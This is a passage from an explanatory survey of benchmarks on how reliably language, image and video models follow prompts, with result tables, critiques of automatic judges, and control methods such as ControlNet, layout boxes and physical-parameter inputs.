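Models performed much better when they wrote out their working before answering. When GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort was set to low, its consistency fell from 98.3% to 57.2% on a group of questions about arithmetic, symbols and strict formatting rules. Across the 18 models, higher effort added an average of 28.5 percentage points on questions that required following such rules. A user who picks a faster setting to save time or money may therefore get a model that follows instructions noticeably less reliably.

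### Changes from one generation to the next

Consistency has improved quickly. The table shows results on all of Humanity's First Exam, including images, at the highest effort the researchers tested.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct consistently |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
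| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.3% | 36.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.3% | 47.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.6% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The comparison is unfair to some of the older models. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of models had failed it, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were on that panel. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is better evidence, because neither model was on the panel. Everyday questions would also produce fewer errors than these, because they wouldn't be selected this way.

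Size alone doesn't explain such gains. On IFEval++, Llama 3.3 70B scored 71.0%, compared with 57.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model of the same size. Newer models can also score lower than their predecessors. Across all the LIFT tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.80, compared with 0.84 for GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.76, compared with 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.8. Some prompts written for one model may therefore work less well after an upgrade.

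There is much less evidence of progress on side effects. In Chang and colleagues' test, newer and larger models were better calibrated but changed the wrong attributes almost as much as older and smaller ones did, and the newest of those models date from 2025. IFEval++, LIFT and Humanity's First Exam don't measure side effects, because they check only whether an output meets the stated requirements. A model could get a perfect score on all three and still make every text more formal when asked to make it harder to read.

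The preference for formal language persists. The small models in the *GenCtrl* experiments leaned toward it, and *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) reports a similar imbalance across nine models. On a measure that combines style with relevance, the models scored 99.2% when prompted for formal text and 41.5% when prompted for informal text.

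## Automated tests of image models

Image models have improved so much on simple requests that the program used to score the best-known test, GenEval, is no longer reliable for them. The test has 553 prompts, each with at most two kinds of object and no number above four. When Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt introduced it in *GenEval* (2023), the best open model got 61% of the pictures right, and no model got more than 15% right when the prompt specified a position. Recent models score about 90% overall, according to Hu and colleagues.

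### Simple requests

GenEval scores images with an object detector, which is used to find and count objects and compare their positions, and with CLIP, which is used to identify their colors. In 2023 its scores matched people's judgments 83% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 88% of the time. But the detector was trained on ordinary photographs, which usually show a dining table from above with chairs or people around it, and it failed to find the table in a picture by a newer model.

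In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human judgments to measure this drift. The table gives the percentage of correct pictures, and its last column is for longer versions of the same prompts.

| Model | Scored by program | Scored by people | Scored by people, longer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | not tested |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 92.8 |
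| FLUX.1 dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 95.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 94.8 |
| Nano Banana | 75.4 | 93.1 | 96.7 |

The program's score was about right for the oldest model but 17.7 points too low for Nano Banana. *EPIC* (2026) reports a similar problem. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of 227 pictures that the program rejected. Gong and Gong's comparison of GenEval scores therefore probably overstated the weaknesses it showed in counting and position.

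The longer prompts helped FLUX.1 dev most, probably because its developers trained it on long captions. These prompts described the same objects, colors and positions as the short ones, but they eliminated about four fifths of the model's failures. The model could evidently draw nearly everything in the test, so most of its shortfall on short prompts was a steerability gap.

Checking and revising the picture also works. *RAISE* (2026) describes software that does this repeatedly and scores 0.94 on GenEval without further training of the image model. Its checks rely partly on detection tools, so it may favor pictures that the scoring program can read easily.

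### Several requirements in one prompt

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with 3 to 10 elements (objects, attributes, numbers and relations). One of the longest describes seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. People judged the images for half of the test. The best model, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85.3% of the elements right, but got every element right in only 35.8% of the prompts.

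These two figures are consistent, because a model that gets each element right 85.3% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 38% of such prompts. However, the leading models' success rate was close to zero on the longest prompts. If errors were independent, it would be 10% to 20%. Either the models make more mistakes per element in crowded scenes, or the longest prompts contain more of the difficult kinds of element. The models had the most difficulty with counting, spatial relations and actions such as chasing. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative positions only 60% of the time.

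Rewriting helped less here than on the old test. It raised the share of prompts that FLUX.1 dev got entirely right from 15.3% to 29.5%, but Nano Banana's share rose only from 31.0% to 32.3%.

Newer scoring programs have problems too. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) compared three automatic scorers with four people's ratings of 500 pictures on a scale from 1 to 5. GenEval's scores had a correlation of −0.03 with the ratings, effectively none. The paper's own scorer did better, at 0.22, but this fell to 0.10 when the average ratings were not rounded. Small differences between models on tests like these are therefore weak evidence that one follows prompts better than another.

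### GenOlympiad

Hu and colleagues tried to make a test that is hard for image models but easy to check. Claude Opus 5 proposed about 1,600 tasks based on examples written by people, and filtering left 801. The tasks include drawing sheet music from code, a view in a mirror, and 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. The median prompt is 169 words long.

To score the dice pictures, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that can read images, first answers easy questions, such as whether the picture contains many dice. If any answer is no, the picture gets zero. The software then locates each die, draws a box around it, and has the model check whether the box fits. It repeats this until the box is right or it runs out of attempts. The model reads the number on each die, and an ordinary program counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which the picture meets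 every requirement, while the relaxed score gives partial credit.

Drawing the evidence on the picture raised the system's agreement with people from 68.4% to 91.5% on 117 questions that needed it. The remaining errors make the test slightly too strict. In a broader check, the system rejected 13 of 187 answers that people accepted, and accepted 4 of 178 that people rejected. When the software can't locate the objects, it leaves the task out of the model's score. This happens more often with weaker models, so if the omitted pictures are mostly wrong, those models' scores are too high.

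Nano Banana Pro had the best strict score among image generators, 23.9, followed by Seedream 5.0 Pro with 15.1 and GPT-Image-2.5 with 14.9. No open model scored above 3.5. OpenAI's models have improved steadily, from 5.2 for GPT-Image-1 to 10.2 for GPT-Image-2 and 14.9 for GPT-Image-2.5. But GPT-Image-2 was one of five models whose failures determined which tasks stayed in the test, so the latest gain may look larger than it was.

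A second attempt would rarely help. GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9 in one run and 14.2 in another, and got the same result on 702 of the 801 tasks. A user who made two attempts at each task and kept the better picture would still fail on roughly 80% of them.

### Rewritten prompts and pictures drawn by code

Hu and colleagues then had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5. The image model's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program to draw each picture instead of using an image generator. The table gives the strict scores by type of task.

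| Type of task | GPT-Image-2.5, original prompts | GPT-Image-2.5, rewritten prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol, drawing by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation not given in the prompt | 6.5 | 55.8 | 53.3 |
| Text in the picture | 30.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Scenes contrary to expectation | 23.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Consistency across the picture | 9.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Physical laws | 8.1 | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| World knowledge | 6.8 | 17.8 | 26.0 |
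| Numbers and measurements | 13.2 | 24.3 | 31.6 |
| Symbols, such as sheet music | 20.5 | 30.4 | 42.3 |
| Space and perspective | 18.4 | 12.5 | 28.2 |
| All tasks | 14.9 | 33.0 | 37.5 |

Scores for a single type can vary by up to 7 points between runs, so the apparent fall in the score for space and perspective may be chance. The overall gain from rewriting is much too large to be chance. Each rewritten prompt produced only one picture, so the gain doesn't come from choosing the best of several attempts.

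As in Abdulrahman and colleagues' rewriting experiment, the image model could already draw some of the pictures it had failed to produce, so part of the shortfall is a steerability gap. But the rewriter again did some of the reasoning. One prompt gives three football teams' results and asks for a picture of the last-placed team's captain celebrating, without naming the team. The usual mistake is to show the winners celebrating. A language model can work out that the team in purple came last and put "the captain in purple raises both arms" in the prompt. Advice about phrasing would do little to help a user who couldn't work out the answer.

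Having a model rewrite the prompt was not enough by itself, since a weaker rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B, raised the score only from 14.9 to 15.1. Reasoning probably accounts for much of the gain, especially in tasks with a hidden calculation. But the average still rises from about 14 to 24 over the seven task types that remain when those tasks and the ones about text are excluded.

These figures probably understate how much rewriting can help with difficult prompts in general, because Hu and colleagues tried to exclude tasks that a language model could solve by computing the answer and describing the finished picture. Enough of these tasks evidently remained for rewriting to double the score.

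GPT-5.6 Sol does the reasoning in both of the last two columns, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the image generator contributes to the failures. On the first five types of task, it makes almost no difference whether GPT-5.6 Sol writes a prompt or a program. Code is clearly better for symbols, and for space and perspective. A program can place a line at an exact angle or repeat an instruction 35 times to draw 35 objects, while an image generator has no separate step for counting. Code also scored higher on world knowledge, but that comparison is unfair because the models that wrote code could search the web.

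GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, scored 40.5 by writing code. GPT-4.1 rated its pictures 4.61 out of 10 for aesthetics, below those of GPT-Image-2.5 (5.51) and Nano Banana Pro (5.08), level with Seedream 5.0 Pro's, and well above the original Nano Banana's (2.99). These ratings may not match human taste.

### Closer to ordinary requests

Hu and colleagues removed the tasks that their panel of models found easy from GenOlympiad, so low scores are partly a result of the selection. Nano Banana Pro's score of 23.9 therefore doesn't mean that it fails three quarters of ordinary requests. GenOlympiad's ranking generally agrees with three public rankings based on people's votes, but it is sometimes a poor guide to how much people like a model's pictures. Nano Banana Pro leads the image generators on GenOlympiad but is only in the middle of the public rankings.

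Descriptions of real photographs are closer to everyday use. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, had a language model rate the difficulty of 7,009 such descriptions and gave 48 of the hardest to four image models. One language model wrote a weighted list of requirements and possible errors for each picture, and another checked the picture against it. The score is

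(points for requirements met − penalties for errors) ÷ points possible × 100

with a minimum of zero. For a description of a mailbox shaped like a car, FLUX.2 earned 44 of 54 points but drew an ordinary mailbox on wheels. It also lost 17 points for errors such as a post passing through a tire, which left a score of 50.

| Model | Average score | Requirements missed per picture | Errors added per picture |
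|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 84.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| FLUX.2 | 82.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 65.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 63.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The top two models are too close to rank with one picture per prompt. The grading model is also from the same family as Nano Banana Pro, and nobody checked its results against human judgments. But FLUX.2 clearly does much better on these descriptions than on GenOlympiad, where FLUX.2 pro scored 6.3.

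Part of the difference between the two tests comes from partial credit. Nano Banana Pro's pictures had an average of 1.3 missed requirements and added errors combined. If these were scattered at random, only about 27% of the pictures would have none. They probably cluster in the harder prompts, which would leave more pictures without any. One prompt described four boys on starting blocks numbered 5 to 8. Nano Banana Pro drew four boys but garbled the numbers, while Hunyuan 3.0 drew three boys and numbered the blocks "5/4, 2/5, and 8/6".

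Spatial relations remain difficult for image models even in fairly ordinary scenes. *Everything in Its Place* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SpatialGenEval, a test with 1,230 prompts of about 60 words each. Each prompt combines ten aspects of a scene, such as position, layout, relative size and which object hides another. A model that reads images then answers ten multiple-choice questions about each generated picture without seeing the prompt.

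Seedream 4.0 had the best overall score of 23 models, 62.7%. It scored 83.8% on cause and effect, such as a dropped stone making ripples, but only 32.1% on comparisons of size or quantity and 33.8% on objects that hide one another. Wang and colleagues misleadingly describe low scores on these last two aspects as close to the 20% expected from random answers. The questions include a "none" option and the judge doesn't guess at random, so a model can score well below 20%, as the weakest did with 12.8% and 15.6%.

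The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with people about 80% of the time overall and 73% on the group of questions that includes comparison and hiding. An answer counts only if the judge gets it right in at least four of five rounds, which lowers scores further when its answers vary between rounds. The weakness is probably real, but smaller than the scores suggest.

Wang and colleagues improved three open models by training them on 15,400 generated pictures with captions corrected to match the pictures. Overall scores rose by 4.2 to 5.7 points. This suggests poor training captions are part of the problem.

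### Outlines, depth maps and boxes

Users can avoid some of these problems by giving the generator something other than words. ControlNet, an addition to existing image generators, accepts an outline or a depth map, which is a gray picture whose brightness shows how far away each point is. It leaves the trained network unchanged and adds a trainable copy of part of it, which receives the outline or depth map. Connecting layers add the copy's results to those of the original:

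new value = original value + connecting layer(copy's value)

The connecting layers start at zero, so the generator initially works as before. Developers then train the copy on pictures paired with outlines or depth maps that software extracted from them, and the copy gradually learns to influence the layout.

A line drawing of the compass could specify the needle's angle exactly, but the user would need to draw the compass or find a suitable picture to trace. The prompt would still have to specify the materials, the colors and which end of the needle is red.

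GLIGEN, another system, accepts labeled boxes. The image network uses each box's coordinates and label as extra inputs along with the prompt. On a grid of 64 by 64 positions, two corners of a box carry 24 bits of information, while a choice between "left" and "right" carries one. Boxes therefore work well for specifying positions and sizes, and drawing one per object can also help get the number of objects right. But a box around the compass doesn't determine where the needle points, and two overlapping boxes don't specify which object is in front, though a depth map does.

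Another language model can plan the boxes, as in LayoutGPT, but may plan them incorrectly. In *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models*, Park and Han (2026) tried to get the benefit of a layout without requiring one from the user. They worked with models that can both interpret and generate pictures. When shown correct pictures for the GenEval 2 prompts, these models answered questions about crowded scenes almost as well as about simple ones, but the pictures they generated for the most crowded prompts were nearly always wrong. The models could therefore recognize many combinations they failed to draw.

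During training, Park and Han gave the models rough layouts, produced using the models' own ability to locate objects, then gradually withdrew the layouts. One small model, BLIP-3o 4B, scored 41.5 on position with this method, compared with 36.3 after ordinary training on the same pictures. In a separate comparison, correct layouts raised the overall score from 15.5 to 16.1, while layouts with shuffled labels lowered it to 14.7. These differences are small and come from single training runs, so they only weakly support the idea that the gains come from matching words to regions.

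### Reference images and regional editing

A reference image can show a particular face or fabric that would be hard to describe. The software converts both the image and the prompt into numbers, which the image network uses. The reference doesn't indicate which of its features the user wants to copy, so someone who wants only the face may also get the pose or the lighting. Wu and colleagues count editing from reference images among recent models' strengths, but they find that the models still fail to keep a character's identity consistent across pictures.

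Regional editing generates new content only within an area the user marks, called a mask. In a simple version, after each step the software replaces everything outside the mask with a mixture of noise and the original picture, using less noise each time. After the last step, the area outside the mask is the original again, apart from small differences introduced by compression. Many products also paste the original pixels back. Regional editing thus prevents side effects outside the mask, a protection that editing by conversation usually lacks.

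Inside the mask, the user still depends on the prompt and the seed. A tight mask can also prevent changes that the edit requires. If the user turns the compass needle toward the sun but leaves the needle's shadow outside the mask, the shadow will still point the old way.

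## Automated tests of video models

A video has to be free of visible mistakes for its whole length. Suppose each second of a clip has a 95% chance of meeting that standard, independently of the others. A 4-second clip would then be free of visible mistakes 81% of the time, a 15-second clip 46% and a 30-second clip 21%. Seedance 2.0, which ByteDance released in February 2026, makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds. Its successor, Seedance 2.5, makes clips of up to 30 seconds, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026).

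The prompt doesn't specify most of the movement, lighting and timing. It takes six numbers to describe a camera's position and direction, so a 15-second clip at 24 frames per second involves 2,160 numbers for the camera alone. A smooth path needs far fewer, but "the camera moves slowly toward the boat" doesn't supply any of them.

Real mistakes aren't independent, either. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of post-training for video, describes how small errors in single frames accumulate and interact, so a character's identity can drift over a long clip. Training can't easily remove this problem, partly because stability conflicts with expressive movement and partly because reliable feedback about motion is scarce and expensive. Most current models compress video in time as well as space, which makes precise timing harder to control.

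### Following the prompt

ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0* (2026) compares the company's own model with its competitors, using scores from 1 to 5 in 30 categories of prompt. A score of 3 or more counts as usable, and 4 or more as satisfactory. The evaluation combines automatic measurements with blind reviews by experts, some of them from advertising and game production. The table shows how well four models followed the visual part of the prompt.

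| Type of prompt | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 | Sora 2 Pro | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion and expression | 4.00 | 3.43 | 3.21 | 3.40 |
| Scenes contrary to reality | 4.29 | 3.00 | 3.17 | 3.40 |
| Several instructions combined | 3.71 | 3.14 | 2.14 | 2.40 |
| Abstract challenges | 3.86 | 3.14 | 4.17 | 2.86 |
| Advanced camera movement | 3.46 | 2.85 | 2.50 | 2.40 |
| Special camera shots | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.75 | 2.27 |
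| Creative on-screen text | 3.43 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.67 |
| Visual style | 2.93 | 2.21 | 2.62 | 2.54 |
| Surreal motion | 2.71 | 2.71 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| All 30 categories | 3.43 | 2.78 | 2.81 | 2.59 |

Seedance 2.0 followed the prompt well enough to be usable in 85% of its videos, compared with 54% to 63% for the other three models. Its developer, ByteDance, designed the test, which may overstate the lead. Independent evidence does support some lead. In April 2026, Seedance 2.0 was 79 points ahead of Veo 3.1 on Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of videos. By the usual formula, voters would prefer Seedance about 61% of the time. But they vote for the video they like better, which may not be the one that follows the prompt more closely.

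Differences of a few tenths between models within a category mean little because the published percentages imply only about 326 videos per model, or 11 per category, and fewer for Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1. Larger differences within a single model are more informative. Veo 3.1 scored 3.40 on emotion but 1.67 on creative text, and Kling 3.0 had a similar gap. Sora 2 Pro handled both about equally well, but its scores ranged from 4.17 for abstract challenges to 1.86 for surreal motion. Veo 3.1 also followed instructions about speech better in English, where it scored 3.00, than in Chinese dialects, where it scored 1.20.

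The report also scores the same videos for appearance. When the prompt specified a visual style, Seedance 2.0 scored 4.14 for aesthetics, its joint highest result, but only 2.93 for following the prompt. Presumably the videos looked good but didn't quite match the requested style. Prompts about framing had a similar gap, with 4.13 for aesthetics and 3.13 for following the prompt.

These models are no longer the newest. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* (2026), a Chinese review of video models, reports that Kling 4.0 became generally available in October and that Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash took first place in both Arena video rankings in November. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) suggests another generation is close. Users still complain to DoNews' reviewers about garbled characters on signs and faces that change between shots.

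### Reaching a requested result

*SemComp-Bench* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a video reaches a particular end state. The model receives a picture and an instruction, such as a picture of a banknote and a request to fold it into a turtle. The video may skip the folding, but it has to show the same banknote in the shape of a turtle.

A language model that can read images checks 27 frames from each video. It checks whether the end state appears, whether that state matches the reference picture where it should, whether the important objects stay the same throughout, and whether the scene runs without abrupt switches. A video succeeds only if it passes all four checks. The language model gives a separate reliability score for technical faults such as blur, flicker, garbled text and impossible movements. The table gives percentages for four of the seven video models.

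| Model | End state appears | Matches reference | Objects stay the same | No abrupt switch | All four | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 83.9 | 74.4 | 44.4 | 59.4 | 20.0 | 91.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 87.8 | 70.6 | 58.3 | 79.4 | 37.8 | 79.1 |
| Wan 2.2, 14B | 80.0 | 52.8 | 62.8 | 78.9 | 28.3 | 89.0 |
| Wan 2.2, 5B | 58.9 | 40.0 | 68.9 | 92.2 | 23.3 | 85.4 |

Seedance 2.0 had the best reliability score but passed all four checks only 20% of the time. It carried out more than a fifth of the requests, though, because the end state usually appeared. The low score may partly come from cuts that the instructions hadn't ruled out, since ByteDance promotes the model's ability to tell a story in several shots, and this test can count an ordinary cut to a new viewpoint as an abrupt switch. Objects that change without explanation are a more serious failure than these cuts.

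The smaller Wan model illustrates the conflict between stability and action. It was best at keeping objects and scenes constant, but it reached the end state much less often than the larger models in the table. The test has only 60 cases with one video each, so a score of 20% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Tu and colleagues also tested the larger Wan model without the reference picture. The end state appeared in 38.9% of the videos with a brief instruction of at most 30 words, and in 88.9% with a detailed instruction. The model could evidently produce most of these results, but it needed more information. However, the share of videos in which the objects stayed the same fell from 80.6% with the brief instruction to 31.7% with the detailed one.

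### Separating the request from the physics

A single score for "physical realism" may not distinguish a video of a ball that drops as requested but sinks through a table from a video of a natural-looking ball that never drops. It can also penalize a model for correctly following a request for something unrealistic, such as the surreal motion in ByteDance's test.

Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Question Scene Graph*, separate the two with a series of yes/no questions. They took 65 prompts from an earlier physics test and generated a video for each with four models. In one prompt, two grabber tools drop a tennis ball and a block onto pillows. A language model reads the prompt and writes questions at three levels:

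- **Objects:** Are there two pillows?
- **Actions:** Does one of the tools release the ball?
- **Physics:** Do the pillows compress when something lands on them?

The questions form a graph in which later ones depend on earlier ones. If the ball is missing, the software answers "no" to every question about its fall. Otherwise, the software puts each question to a model that can view video. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

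| Model | Objects | Actions | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Veo 3 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Wan 2.1 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The models nearly always drew the right objects but often failed to show the requested action. Cosmos 2.5, which Nvidia designed to simulate the physical world, did no better on physics than Wan 2.1.

The physics scores still include many failures to follow the request, because a video that omits an action also fails every physics question that depends on it. If the physics questions were spread evenly over the actions, Sora 2 would have passed about 92% of those whose action was present (0.69 ÷ 0.75), and Wan 2.1 about 87%. This rough estimate suggests that missing actions caused more of the failures than bad physics did.

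The judge, GPT-5.5, is the weakest part of the test. Pothiraj and colleagues had people answer 444 of the questions, which covered 30 videos. GPT-5.5 matched the human answers on 88.4% of the questions about objects, 63.4% of those about actions and 64.6% of those about physics. Guessing would give about 50% if "yes" and "no" were equally common. The paper's conclusion that current models can check actions with high precision contradicts these figures. The judge also tends to answer "yes", so the true scores may be lower than those in the table.

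The test's overall scores had a correlation of 0.48 with people's overall ratings, compared with 0.27 to 0.38 for other automatic methods. When people, rather than GPT-5.5, answered the test's questions, the correlation was 0.80, so the questions seem to be good. People also tend to confuse how well a video matches its prompt with how good its physics is. Their ratings for matching the prompt correlated much more strongly with their ratings for physics (0.85) than with those for actions (0.66) or objects (0.44).

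Feedback from the test can improve a video. In a further experiment, GPT-5.5 rewrote the prompt to stress whatever the previous video had missed, and a small Wan 2.2 model generated a new one. The average score rose by nearly 15% after one round and leveled off at about 82% after two. The model could therefore produce some of what it had originally missed when given a revised prompt, though the same automatic questions both guided the rewriting and scored the result.

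*PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger set of 1,115 scenes with eight yes/no questions each. Four open models scored between 71% and 77% with the main judge. Across the models, scores were highest on questions about the number of objects (90%) and lowest on those about appearance, such as a material's surface (66%).

Meng and colleagues report that accuracy fell to about 50% when they replaced specific questions with a general one about whether the video was physically plausible. They conclude that specific questions are essential, but their design practically guarantees the drop. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so a judge that always gives the same answer will be right half the time, however well it understands the video. Agreement with people is a fairer comparison. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, this correlation was weak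 for both types of question, and only slightly higher for the specific questions (0.25) than for the general one (0.20).

Automatic judges are more useful for ranking models than for assessing a single video, because their errors partly average out over many videos. In Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits' *WORLDJEN* (2026), seven people compared videos from six models in pairs and agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. A language model that rated the videos on up to 16 aspects still ranked the six models in the same order as the people did. However, it judged motion and physics from roughly the first two seconds of each clip. *WORLDJEN* argues that faults in motion and physics are most apparent at the start, but the test would miss errors that accumulate later.

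### Exact control over movement

Users can give some video models images, video and audio as well as text. Seedance 2.0 accepts up to 9 images, 3 video clips and 3 audio clips with a prompt, and Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips. A first and a last frame set where a movement starts and ends, but not the path between them. A reference video can supply a camera path, but that path may not suit a scene with a different layout.

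Another approach is to give the model physical quantities as inputs. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explicit Physical Parameter Control and Benchmarking for Video Generation*, added such inputs to the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 and trained the resulting model, PhyParam, on 130,000 videos from a physics simulator. The user provides a starting picture, marks the objects, and sets the scene's gravity and each object's mass, friction, bounciness and applied force. A routing rule in the network connects each object's region only to that object's values, so a force set for one ball isn't applied to its neighbor.

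The test of PhyParam used 380 simulated scenes. One measure was the overlap between an object's position in the generated video and its correct position in the simulation, where 100 would be perfect. PhyParam scored 17.8, compared with 11.4 for the original model, which received the physical values in words. Without the routing rule, which connects the values to the right objects, the score was 11.9, so nearly all of the gain came from that rule. The share of plausibility checks passed rose from 56.3% to 69.5%. An overlap of 17.8 is still low, which suggests that objects often moved believably but ended up in the wrong place.

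PhyParam handles only compact, rigid objects, not cloth, liquids or bodies with joints. It treats every force as acting on an object's center, so it has no input for the twisting force that would turn a compass needle.

The system described in *World Narrative Model for Highly Controllable Video Generation* starts from an editable 3D scene instead. Software builds a rough version of the scene from the user's text and references. The user can then move objects, set the angles of a character's joints, adjust the lights and draw the camera's path. The software renders the scene in untextured frames, which Seedance 2.0 uses as a reference video for the finished clip.

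Professional judges compared the new system with ordinary prompting and with prompts that included reference images and videos. They rated its control as equal or better in 73% and 67% of comparisons, respectively. It did best on camera paths, where the figures were 77% and 70%. In a user study, the team also measured how much work each shot took.

| | Attempts per shot | Minutes in total | Control accuracy, rated 1 to 5 |
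|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, usual method | 18.6 | 74.2 | 2.4 |
| Novices, 3D scene | 5.1 | 29.8 | 4.3 |
| Professionals, usual method | 9.4 | 46.7 | 3.4 |
| Professionals, 3D scene | 3.2 | 24.1 | 4.6 |

Each attempt took longer with the 3D scene, about 5.8 minutes instead of 4.0 for novices and 7.5 instead of 5.0 for professionals. But users needed so many fewer attempts that they spent less time overall. The developers ran the study themselves and acknowledge that it was small, so the exact amount of time saved is uncertain.

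Only the 3D scene is deterministic, although the team describes the results that way. Seedance 2.0 still generates the faces, textures and fine movement from random noise. This may be why professionals needed about three attempts per shot even after setting the layout and camera exactly.

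## Experiments on the inside of models

The automated tests changed the prompt and scored the output. Researchers who have a model's weights can also change one thing inside the generation process, such as the starting noise or the network's internal numbers, while keeping everything else the same. This gives better evidence of whether a model lacks an ability or has one that the prompt does not bring out.

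### Changing only the number

Yue and Vance used this approach to study what a number word does in an image model. Using the same starting noise, they could ask for twelve desks and then for twenty-five, so any difference between the two pictures had to come from the number word.

Every prompt had the form "a photo of twelve cribs", with a number from 2 to 30. People counted the objects in 3,088 images from the study by clicking on each one, without knowing the requested number. Two people counted each image, and a third counted it if the first two disagreed, which happened often with dense crowds. When separate groups counted the same large crowds again, the final counts differed by only about 13% on average.

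The main measure compares pairs of pictures that start from the same noise. If c is the smaller request, c′ the larger one and n the number of objects drawn, then

order = probability that n(c′) > n(c), given that n(c′) ≠ n(c)

An order of 1 means that whenever two requests produce different counts, the larger request produces more objects. An order of 0.5 means that asking for more objects does not consistently raise or lower the count. For example, a model that draws 9, 15 and 21 objects when asked for 12, 20 and 25 is never exactly right, but its order is 1. A model that draws 12, 8 and 10 for the same requests is exactly right once, but only one of its three pairs is in the right order.

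For comparison, the researchers simulated a "loose estimator", which aims for the requested number but usually misses. The table gives people's counts for 16 kinds of object.

| Model | Order, 2 to 8 | Order, 12 to 25 | Exactly right, 12 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.80 | 0.57 | 4% |
| SDXL | 0.89 | 0.65 | 3% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 0.89 | 0.73 | 13% |
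| Qwen-Image | 0.99 | 0.78 | 21% |
| Simulated loose estimator | 0.85 to 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.80 | 5% to 7% |

All five models followed small numbers, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1 dev stopped doing so soon after ten. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew a median of 4.5 to 8.5 objects for any larger number, and FLUX.1 dev drew only one or two when asked for thirty. FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image followed the number loosely up to 25. With so few kinds of object, each order past ten has a margin of error of more than 0.1, so most of the ranking is uncertain. The choice of objects also matters, since SDXL scored 0.78 on a different set.

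Exact-match scores, which most counting benchmarks use, are misleading in this range. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is right 4% of the time and the loose estimator 5% to 7%, so their scores are similar even though only the estimator's count changes with the number requested. Average error can be more misleading, because a model that drew sixteen objects every time would be off by 27% on average past ten, while the looser version of the estimator would be off by 38%. Automatic counters can reverse the result. One counted fewer objects in FLUX.2 klein's pictures when the prompt asked for 25 than when it asked for 12, while people counted more.

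### What decides the size of a crowd

Yue and Vance then compared the effect of a new number with the effects of other changes in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One change replaced only the fine detail of the starting noise, meaning patterns smaller than about an eighth of the picture. In the table, a layout score of 1 would mean that the broad areas of light and dark stayed the same. A count change of 0.5 means that one crowd is roughly 1.6 times as large as the other. An object detector counted objects of 64 kinds.

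| Change | Layout kept, large requests | Count change, 2 to 8 | Count change, 12 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new number | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| A new seed | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| The same number in digits | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| New fine detail in the noise | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

When a prompt asks for only a few objects, changing the requested number affects how many the model produces far more than anything else does. When it asks for many, replacing "twelve" with "thirty" changes the count about as much as replacing "twelve" with "12", and in no consistent direction. The broad pattern of the noise still determines the layout, but the number of objects in it depends heavily on fine random detail.

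The number in the prompt reaches the image network. A simple program that read the encoded prompt put large numbers in the right order 89% of the time, compared with 98% for small ones. Changing the number word for the first five of the 40 generation steps changed the count in 64% of cases, but only 46% of those changes were in the right direction.

Amplifying the word's effect did not help. The researchers also measured how the network's prediction changes between "two" and "four" and added that difference to a request for twelve. This lowered the median number of objects from eight to four. These results fit the explanation that some requests give the generator no usable direction, and they count against the idea that the encoder loses the number.

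### Planting the count in the noise

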